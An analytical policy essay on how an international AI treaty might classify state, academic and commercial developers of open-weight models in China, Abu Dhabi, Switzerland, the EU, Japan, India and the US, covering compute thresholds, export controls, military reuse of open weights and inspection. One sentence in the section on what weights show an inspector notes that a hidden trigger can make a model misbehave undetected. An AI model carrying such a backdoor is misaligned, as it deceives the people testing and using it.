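BIS treats any dealing with a listed body as a warning sign, so a cautious legal department might avoid BAAI's models even though the law allows their use. Others pay less attention to the listing. Zhipu had been on the list for well over a year when it released GLM-5.2, and evaluators at the US standards agency NIST judged the model "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time, according to the National Law Review.

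The newest American rule also concerns computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The limit is roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. If these were H100s, they would take about ten weeks to do Intern-S1-Pro's added pre-training, so the rule could slow an institute that rents computing abroad.

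Data centres and chip sellers must also check whether customers belong to Chinese state-owned enterprises. Ownership matters when someone in China rents chips, but not when they download weights. It is unclear whether a public institution such as Zhejiang Lab, which is not an enterprise, would count.

### One model in four pairs of hands

Suppose a Chinese company that sells hosted access to its models trains one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute estimated earlier for Alibaba's Qwen3, and publishes the weights. A city-funded institute trains the model further on scientific papers, using 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and publishes the result under its own name. A drone company spends 10^22 FLOP adapting the institute's version to plan inspection flights over power lines. It sells the finished product and posts the adapted weights for free. An army unit downloads them and uses them to plan reconnaissance.

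Each of the four positions suggests a different treaty. A state-developer treaty would hold governments responsible for their own bodies and let them choose how to regulate companies. An academic treaty would bind every developer but exempt research until release. A commercial treaty would follow the EU's rules for providers. The sample clause in the section on ownership would require declarations of training runs by size and state involvement.

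| Who acts | State-developer treaty | Academic treaty | Commercial treaty | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes a model | Only what its government chooses to require | Company tests and documents the model | Company has a provider's duties | Government makes a reasonable effort to declare the run |
| The institute trains it further and republishes it | Government supervises and tests | No duties in training; full duties from release | Probably no provider's duties | Government declares the run in full |
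| The drone company adapts it | Only what its government chooses to require | Company tests and documents its version | Duties for the product it sells | Nothing, since the run is too small |
| The army unit runs it | Nothing, if the treaty excludes defence | Nothing, if the treaty excludes defence | Nothing, since it supplies nobody | Nothing, since it trains nothing |

The bottom row is empty under every treaty, although the army's use is probably what most worries the other parties. All three developers could truthfully say they had done no military work. A government that wanted its army to benefit from the institute's research could let the institute publish, without giving it an order. A rule on military use, like the one on human control that Trump and Xi reportedly discussed, could fill the gap, but it would have to bind the army directly because nobody higher up the chain could enforce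 it.

A state-developer treaty would have the opposite weakness at the top. It would bind the institute because a city funds it, but might require very little of the company, which did more than six times as much training. The sample clause also places the weaker duty on the company's larger run, because both runs are below 10^25 FLOP and only the institute's has state funding.

The commercial result depends on how much computation the institute added relative to the company's. It added 16%, well short of the third that normally makes a modifier the provider. The company would therefore still answer for its original model, and nobody would owe a provider's duties for the institute's changes.

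The institute could have had duties if the company had kept its figures secret. When a modifier cannot know or estimate the original computation, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, and the institute's run would be 24 times that. If the institute had duties, it would have to document only its own changes, and the open-source exceptions would remove much of that work.

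Several modest modifications can together carry a model over a threshold. If three unrelated institutes in turn each added 30% to the training compute of the version they received, a model that started at 5 × 10^24 FLOP would end at about 1.1 × 10^25. The guidelines count the compute used to train inherited weights, so the last version would be over the threshold for systemic risk, yet none of the three institutes would have passed the one-third test. The Commission calls that test indicative of whether a modification has significantly changed a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, and says that its approach may change as technology and the market evolve. A treaty could set a firm rule by making whoever crosses the threshold responsible, however small the last modification.

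### Llama in Chinese military research

In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had adapted an early version of Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model, into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering questions on military subjects. They further trained the model on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

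Meta's terms of use banned military applications, and the company called the use unauthorised but had no means of stopping it. American export rules would not have stopped the download either, since Llama's weights were public.

The report established less about Chinese military power than some coverage implied. The claim that ChatBIT worked well came from its makers, Reuters could not confirm its abilities, and a research paper does not show that any unit used the tool. The report is much better evidence on classification, because an inspector examining Meta, a private American company, would not have learned that the Chinese army's researchers were using its model. A treaty that held developers responsible for any military use of their published weights would have made Meta responsible for ChatBIT.

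Since then the evidence has shifted to Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that tenders from Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek far more often than Alibaba's Qwen, and that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Tenders are stronger evidence of intended use than research papers because they describe what a buyer wants, but they don't show that the systems work.

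A few months earlier, an American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military. That allegation is much more serious than saying the army had downloaded a published model. Under a treaty, evidence of a contract, a private version of a model or engineers on loan would distinguish a developer that helps an army from one that only publishes its models. The same distinction would apply to BAAI if details of the American allegation against it emerged.

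### What weights show an inspector

Open weights let an inspectorate test a model without the developer's permission and repeat the test when methods improve. Two governments that distrust each other could run the same file and compare the results. With a hosted service, neither could be sure the developer had not changed the model between tests.

Outside evaluators already test open-weight models. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released about six months earlier. *China's AI Policies*, an unfinished draft by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, argues that open weights support independent evaluation and outside scrutiny that closed services allow only in part. Jernite works for Hugging Face, which hosts such models,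 but the CAISI tests support the argument.

Sceptics reply that applying a treaty on training requires knowing how the developer made the model, and that the weights show little of this. The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded project that rates how open models are, assesses Intern-S1-Pro on a page titled *Intern-S1*. The page records public weights and an open licence, but no information on data sources and no training code. It wrongly dates the model to March 2024 instead of February 2026. The laboratory's own papers describe some of the scientific data but don't give a full list of sources, so outsiders can't check what the model learned from.

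The gap in the data matters less under EU law because developers covered by the open-source exceptions must still publish a summary of their training content. The guidelines keep this duty because an open licence may reveal little about the data. If the laboratory's uploads count as commercial, it will have to publish this summary for a model as large as Intern-S1-Pro.

The weights also leave the amount of computation open. An inspector can read from the published files that Intern-S1-Pro activates about 22 billion parameters at a time. The number of tokens that would take a model of that size to 10^25 FLOP is then:

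10^25 ÷ (6 × 22 × 10^9) ≈ 7.6 × 10^13, or about 76 trillion tokens

The laboratory reports using six trillion tokens for its own added pre-training, but inspectors cannot confirm or refute that number from the weights. A developer could help them check such a figure by giving them saved copies of the model from different stages of training, along with the data. Inspectors could then rerun a short stretch of the training and see whether they got the same result. This would require far more openness than publishing the finished weights.

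Openness can even make the official count of computation less complete. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider must include the computation it used to generate private synthetic data, even for examples it discarded, but may leave out the computation for publicly accessible synthetic data. If an institute used a large model to write millions of worked solutions and published them, it could leave that computation out of its total.

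Published weights give no information about the models an institute keeps private. Even with the weights, testers can miss a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only in particular circumstances. China could reasonably cite an institute's open releases as a reason for inspectors to trust its declarations about the released models, but those releases would be a poor reason to excuse the institute from declaring anything else.

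### Open models as a global public good

China presents its open models as a contribution to the world. Jernite and colleagues describe two documents it published in July 2025. The Global AI Governance Action Plan treats AI as a global public good, and the International Open-Source AI Cooperation Initiative calls for sharing advanced technology to lower barriers to entry. A year later, at the Shanghai conference where countries signed the WAICO agreement, President Xi described China's open-weight models in the same terms, according to The Irish Times. He also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

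Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who sits on a UN advisory body on AI, made a serious argument for openness in Global Times (2026). He said it brings competition, which lowers costs and lets ordinary users share in the progress. The state-run newspaper put total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. That number probably includes many repeats, but Alibaba's Qwen models also appear to be widely used, as the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. A ministry in a poor country that downloads an open model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides later, as the Anthropic episode showed.

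Critics answer that openness also serves China's own interests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls it the "secret sauce" of companies that were following the leaders, because it won them trust and worldwide adoption at the cost of revenue. This motive doesn't make the models less useful to the people who download them, but it suggests that companies might stop publishing once they no longer need the publicity. A government that relied on their next model would have no claim to it. Critics also object that a model nobody can withdraw is as available to an army as to anyone else.

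The Chinese government has since moved to restrict some releases. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft covers models trained on important Chinese data and sets thresholds of 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters, and a top-ten place in relevant world rankings. The open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a similar release could need Beijing's permission if passing any one threshold is enough.

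The commerce ministry calls the controls targeted and says they would not cover access to certain AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Foreigners could then use a powerful Chinese model on the developer's servers but might not get the weights. Xi's speech contrasted that arrangement with China's. The ministries were due to take comments until 15 November, and the final rules could be looser.

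Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters and was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP, so it is below both size limits. The ranking could still cover a later model in the series if the ministries count science tests, because the laboratory leads on some of them. A specialised model such as GeoGPT might come under the rule on important data, depending on how the ministries define that term.

It is also unclear whether uploading a model counts as exporting it. According to ChinaTalk, exporters of the listed technologies must already register, among other steps, before licensing them abroad. An open licence grants rights to foreigners as well as to Chinese users, so uploading a covered model might count.

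China's public-good argument also affects the state-developer view. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state can become responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. General praise for open models is probably too vague to meet that test, and it would apply to Moonshot AI as much as to BAAI. An official statement that presented a particular institute's model as China's gift to other countries would come much closer.

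Export licences would also affect the test of control. One sign that officials control an institute is that they can decide whether it publishes weights. If the draft becomes law and covers uploads, officials will have that power over every Chinese developer of a large enough model, so the power will no longer help distinguish an institute from a company.

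## Public institutes outside China under the same tests

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Switzerland, Japan, India and the EU also spend public money on large language models, and the United States gives federal research money to a private institute that makes them. Unless a treaty named China, a definition written with BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory in mind would apply to these developers as well.

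### Seven developers in 2026

| Developer | Recent model | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Falcon-Emirati (October 2026) | 7 billion | Unclear |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, Abu Dhabi | K2 Horizon (September 2026) | 0.9 to 375 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 (July 2026) | 8 and 70 billion | Apache 2.0 for the 2025 version |
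| OpenEuroLLM, EU | Prelude 9B (December 2026) | 9 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| National Institute of Informatics, Japan | LLM-jp-4.1 (September 2026) | 8.6 to 33 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| BharatGen, India | Param2 (February 2026) | 17 billion | Unclear |
| Allen Institute for AI, United States | DR Tulu 2 (December 2026) | 4 billion | Unclear; weights, data and code are public |

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. Its Falcon 180B was one of the largest open-weight models of 2023, but its recent models are small and specialised. Falcon-Emirati is for the Emirati dialect of Arabic, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati*. Falcon Perception, which interprets images, has only about 600 million parameters, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE unveils Falcon Perception in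 push for AI independence*.

Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) opened in 2020, according to *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026). Its K2 Horizon family, which is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, is much more ambitious than TII's recent work. The largest of the six models has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time, according to *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1-Pro has about the same number of active parameters.

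Apertus comes from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano. Version 1.5 can process images and sound as well as text, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). A year after its launch, Apertus had passed four million downloads, but weaknesses on important tasks still made it less competitive, according to Ibrahim's *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (2026). Other developers had built more than 100 models from it, including one from SEA-LION, Singapore's public language-model programme.

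Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague leads OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities and companies that includes Aleph Alpha and LightOn. Its budget is about 860 million Czech crowns (roughly €35 million), mostly from grants, according to Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*. The consortium trained Prelude 9B on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 chips of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy (OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*).

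Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) develops LLM-jp with a subsidy from the education ministry. Professors from several universities lead the project's working groups on data, training and evaluation, according to the programme for NII's *LLMC シンポジウム* (2026).

BharatGen operates from a technology hub at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, with support from India's Department of Science and Technology (Business Standard's *BharatGen to launch 17B-parameter multilingual AI model at AI Impact Summit* (2026)). A department programme provided Rs 235 crore to start it, and the electronics ministry's IndiaAI Mission allocated another Rs 900 crore, roughly $100 million, according to The Hans India's *India bets big on public digital infrastructure model for AI with BharatGen*.

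The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle is a private non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It makes the Olmo language models and publishes their training data and code. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia also support a $152 million project there, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*.

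### Four tests

Each cell below gives the label that a test suggests and the reason for it.

| Developer | Who founded it? | Who pays? | Who can direct its work? | How do its models reach users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII | State: Abu Dhabi's research council | State: probably the same council | State: the council | Commercial in part: free weights, and a company that sells services |
| MBZUAI | State: Abu Dhabi | State: probably mostly Abu Dhabi | Academic on paper: a university president | Commercial in part: free weights, and access through cloud companies |
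| Apertus | State: two federal universities | State: the federal budget, for the most part | Academic: professors lead the project | Academic at source; companies sell access |
| OpenEuroLLM | Academic: universities, with companies | State: mostly public grants | Academic: Charles University leads | Academic: free weights meant for research |
| LLM-jp | State: a national research institute | State: the education ministry | Academic: the institute and professors | Academic: free weights and a trial service mainly for researchers |
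| BharatGen | State and academic: a ministry's programme at a university | State: two ministries | Unclear: a chief executive, with ministries controlling the money | Mixed: state bodies, insurers and health firms |
| Ai2 | None of the three: a private donor | Mostly private, with a federal grant | None of the three: a private board | Academic: free weights, data and code |

Six of the seven developers are state bodies under the funding test, but probably only TII is one under the direction test. The tests give different results for Apertus, OpenEuroLLM, LLM-jp and MBZUAI. Whether they also differ for BharatGen depends on how much power its ministries have over individual projects.

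Ai2 doesn't fit any of the three labels, because it isn't a state body or a university and it gives its models away. Its federal money wouldn't matter under a test based on a developer's main funder, but it would under the nuclear-style rule, where any state funding is enough. Ai2 is a private non-profit, which is almost exactly how BAAI describes itself, but in Ai2's case outsiders know who founded it and who provides most of its money.

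BharatGen is harder to classify because it serves both government and commercial customers. Kanchwala calls it a government-backed company in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*. It has built a system with the state of Maharashtra for the urban development and revenue departments, and a health company uses its models in an application for doctors and patients, according to Voice&Data's *BharatGen launches 17B AI model in 22 Indian languages*. The programme releases its models as public digital goods, which organisations can run on their own machines. A treaty that classified developers by their customers would treat BharatGen as a state developer in its work with Maharashtra and as a commercial one when the health company uses its models.

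Czech academics lead OpenEuroLLM, the EU pays for much of it, and the computer is in Italy. If a treaty made whoever funds a run declare it, the Czech, Italian and EU authorities could each expect one of the others to do so, a problem that a single country's institute does not raise. The nuclear system has dealt with this problem by dividing the declarations between Euratom, the EU's nuclear body, and the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states. All of them are parties to the Additional Protocol.

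The EU also pays for AI development outside universities. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). A funding test would put this consortium in the same category as Hajič's, which a university leads, so even within Europe public funding is a poor guide to what kind of developer a treaty is dealing with.

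### A research council with a company to sell its models

On public evidence, TII looks more like an arm of the state than BAAI does. Faisal Al Bannai is secretary-general of the council above TII and also advises the UAE's president. When TII launched Falcon-Emirati, he praised the country's ability to "set our own priorities". That remark doesn't prove that he chooses which models TII trains, but TII's chain of command is published, unlike BAAI's.

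In 2023 the council also launched AI71, a company to sell services built on Falcon. TII develops the models and publishes their weights, AI71 finds paying customers, and the same government body backs both. TII and AI71 are more closely tied than Tsinghua and Zhipu, whose key shareholders are reportedly individuals.

The split between TII and AI71 would matter mainly if a treaty exempted state bodies. Abu Dhabi could then train models inside TII, outside the treaty, and leave AI71 with only the duties of a company that uses someone else's model. Drafters could close this gap with the test from EU competition law described earlier, under which an owner that helps to manage a company is itself engaged in business. If the council chose AI71's products, the exemption would not apply to the models behind them. Inspectors would need the council's minutes to show this, and Abu Dhabi would probably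 be reluctant to supply them.

TII's licence for Falcon 180B let companies use the model in their products free of charge but required separate permission to sell hosted access to it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence with that restriction would not count as open source. By licence terms alone, Falcon 180B was a more commercial release than Intern-S1-Pro, which anyone may host and sell.

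A military label would be just as disputable. TII's other research centres include one for directed energy, the field that covers laser weapons, and one for propulsion. Al Bannai earlier ran EDGE, Abu Dhabi's state-owned arms group. None of this shows that an army uses Falcon. The United States listed BAAI over models allegedly built for defence, but in 2025 it approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose shareholders include the state investor Mubadala. Good relations with the United States seem to have mattered more than state ownership.

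MBZUAI belongs to the same government but would probably get a different label because it is a university. Al Bayan's *جامعة محمد بن زايد تطلق مجموعة «K2 Horizon» للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the university's president, Eric Xing, connected K2 Horizon to the UAE's national decision to build AI. The university also trains 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents. Customers can get K2 Horizon through cloud companies such as AWS and Cerebras, so MBZUAI looks more like a business under the supply test. Its foundation-model institute has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris, which would give American and French regulators a claim on some of its work.

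If a treaty exempted research bodies, MBZUAI would have the best claim to exemption of any developer in Abu Dhabi, and it makes the emirate's largest current models. The government could also move TII's Falcon team to the university, where the same people could train the same model with the same money under an academic label. A test based on the training run or the release would give the same result before and after the move.

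### A public model made by professors

Apertus meets almost every formal condition for a state product. ETH Zurich and EPFL are federal institutions that get most of their funding from the federal government. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, appoints their presidents on the proposal of the board that oversees both institutions. Alps, the supercomputer used to train the model, belongs to a national centre that ETH Zurich runs.

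The rule suggested earlier for China, which presumes state control when officials appoint the director, would therefore cover ETH Zurich as well as Zhejiang Lab. Switzerland could rebut the presumption with public documents. Its constitution guarantees freedom of research, and a federal law makes its two federal universities autonomous. Requiring this rebuttal every year would make little sense, but a single filing would not be a great burden.

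Two academics lead the Apertus project: Martin Jaggi, a professor at EPFL, and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich's AI centre. The team has published the model's weights, training data and code. Ibrahim's report treats Apertus as something other than a finished commercial product.

More than ten providers offer Apertus, including the telecoms company Swisscom, which is majority-owned by the Swiss state, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Phoeniqs, a cloud company, runs its own copies in Zurich and Basel and markets them to customers including banks and hospitals (IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*). Proton offers the model in its assistant, Lumo, and passes anonymised chats to the researchers if users agree. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents in-house. Apertus, a public university model, therefore has state and private customers, much like the Chinese institutes'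 models, and data from some of its users helps to improve the next version.

In June 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative's *APERTVS.ai* described Apertus as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements". This would make it hard for the team to argue that it never expected anyone in the EU to build products on Apertus, though it doesn't amount to an admission that the universities are commercial providers.

Even the reason for making the model is partly political. Schlag told a Zurich conference that Switzerland could not take access to foreign AI for granted, and Blick cites Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude models in June, after the American export order, as an example. China gives similar reasons for wanting its own models. A treaty that inferred state direction from talk of national independence would have to do so for Zurich too.

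Academic is still the best label for Apertus, since nobody has produced evidence that the Swiss government chose what to train or whether to publish it. The label would cause little difficulty if the models stayed modest, but Apertus 2.0 may be too large for that. Schlag says it will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure, and training is already under way on thousands of chips. Alps uses Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100, and about 3,200 H100s could reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in three months. Apertus 2.0 could therefore cross the threshold before any Chinese public institute is known to have done so, though it is unclear how long the main run will last or how many chips it uses at once. Blick expects the model's release in early 2027.

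### The symmetry problem

Any test based on public funding that covers Shanghai AI Laboratory also covers Apertus, the Swiss model. The published numbers don't support separating the two on the grounds that only Apertus is a small academic exercise.

The rule of thumb from earlier sections, six operations per active parameter for each token, gives these rough totals for pre-training:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Computation |
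|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026), added training only | 22 billion | 6 trillion | 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Prelude 9B (2026) | 9 billion | 10 trillion | 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The Swiss universities used about eight times as much new computation for Apertus as Shanghai AI Laboratory did for Intern-S1-Pro. If the count includes the training that Intern-S1-Pro inherited from Alibaba's Qwen3 and the laboratory's own Intern-S1, the Chinese total is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as the Swiss total. The Chinese model is more capable because it started from a strong company model, is newer, and was built with more efficient methods. A treaty with a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP that counted only new training would cover Apertus but not Intern-S1-Pro.

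Such estimates can be rough when the number of tokens is missing, as it is for Param2. BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, said that training had used about 4,000 chips for over a month (Padmanabhan (2026), in *'Most real-world use cases don't need trillion-parameter AI'*). If they were H100s at 40% of full speed, that would be at least 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But a model with 17 billion parameters would need some 40 trillion tokens to use that much, four times as many as Prelude. Param2 would need even more because only some of its parameters are active at a time. The chips were probably slower, idle for part of the time or busy with other experiments. An inspector who relied on chip counts alone might therefore overestimate the compute used in an Indian or Chinese run.

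The alternative to a funding test is the direction test, which classifies an institute by whether officials can dismiss its director, stop a training run or withhold the weights. This test comes closer to what worries governments about the Chinese institutes and would probably exempt Apertus, but it relies on facts that outsiders can't easily check. Public evidence shows that a government appoints the heads of both Zhejiang Lab and ETH Zurich. They differ in how the government behaves after the appointment, and a government that gives no instructions leaves no record to prove it.

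The test is easier to check when applied to computing power, because somebody has to allocate it in writing. The IndiaAI Mission gave BharatGen its chips, and the public owners of the Leonardo supercomputer gave OpenEuroLLM time on it. Whoever allocates the chips can stop a run by taking them back. Inspectors could read the allocation agreements without learning anything about the model. However, this version would treat most of the seven developers as dependent on a state, and it would reveal little about whether officials had ever used their power to stop a run.

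Ai2's recent history suggests that a funder may control an institute without any sign of it in the charter. Ai2's main funder, a foundation, came to prefer applied AI to costly work on frontier models and moved from yearly grants to funding by proposal. In March 2026 Ai2's former chief executive and the leader of Olmo joined Microsoft. The interim chief executive, Peter Clark, promised to continue the work with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, according to 陳, in *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*. Ai2 still publishes models, including the research agent DR Tulu 2, but the foundation changed the institute's direction without having to stop any training runs. A Chinese city could do the same to an institute, and a treaty that counted only direct orders as control would not cover it.

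A treaty would also have to treat military links the same way in India and China. Two former deputy chiefs of India's armed forces sit on BharatGen's new advisory board, which has no power to make decisions. If two retired Chinese generals joined a similar board at BAAI, American officials would probably cite it as a military link. In both cases, membership would be weak evidence about what the institute trains.

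The direction test also reaches into American industry. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. According to Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview. Officials who can hold back a release have one of the three powers in the test, but OpenAI is plainly a company. As with China's draft export controls, the power to block a release is weak evidence on its own that a developer belongs to the state. The test would have to count it only when officials can also appoint the developer's leaders or order particular work, and the same rule would have to apply to China.

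### Should political systems count?

One answer to the symmetry problem is to accept that governments hold similar formal powers but treat countries differently because those powers have different effects in practice. If the Swiss government ordered ETH Zurich to hand an unpublished model to the army, its president could refuse, go to court or tell the press. A director in Shanghai who did so would take a much greater personal risk. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the Party has extensive influence inside universities. A treaty that ignored this would put institutes that can refuse such orders in the same category as those that can't.

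EU data protection law provides a precedent for governments judging each other's legal systems and attaching consequences to the result. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Commission may allow personal data to flow freely to a foreign country only if that country protects it adequately. The Commission must consider the rule of law there and the authorities' access to data.

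The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. A test of legal safeguards, applied honestly, can therefore count against a democracy. The EU could apply its test without any other country's agreement, but a treaty between the United States and China would need the consent of whichever country did worse on the test.

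The written law wouldn't settle the matter either, because China's constitution, like Switzerland's, guarantees freedom of scientific research. The parties would need someone to judge how well each country honours that guarantee, and it is hard to think of a body that both the United States and China would trust to do so.

The UAE would be difficult to place. It has no competitive national elections, and its institutes have clearer links to the government than some of China's do, yet it is an American partner and a large buyer of American chips. China would say that a category containing both the UAE and Switzerland meant "friends of the United States", while Abu Dhabi might not join a treaty that grouped it with China. A treaty may also last for decades, and an institute's classification shouldn't have to be renegotiated whenever a government changes.

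A treaty can treat countries unequally and still work if the distinction rests on an undisputed fact. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives special status to five countries, including China and the United States, because they had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, regardless of their form of government. An AI treaty could likewise distinguish countries by the size of their computing clusters or their largest declared training run, but this would also group China and the United States together, and it would not distinguish a public institute in Shanghai from one in Zurich.

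Differences between political systems are a better reason to vary how much inspectors trust a declaration than to vary who has to make one. Switzerland and China could have to make identical declarations, which inspectors could then check with different intensity. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar. It can reduce routine inspections in a country once it has concluded that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Russia has objected that tailoring inspections to individual states could allow political bias, so an AI inspectorate would need published criteria that any country could meet.

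Openness about training could be one of them. MBZUAI published K2 Horizon's weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. OpenEuroLLM released checkpoints and training logs for Prelude, though in early December it was still preparing the data from the last training phase (GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026)). Such records would allow the partial reruns described earlier, which nobody outside Shanghai AI Laboratory can do for Intern-S1-Pro. If the laboratory published the same records, it could qualify for lighter checks on its declared models without anyone having to rule on China's political system. Inspectors would still need other ways to find undeclared models, in Switzerland as well as in China.
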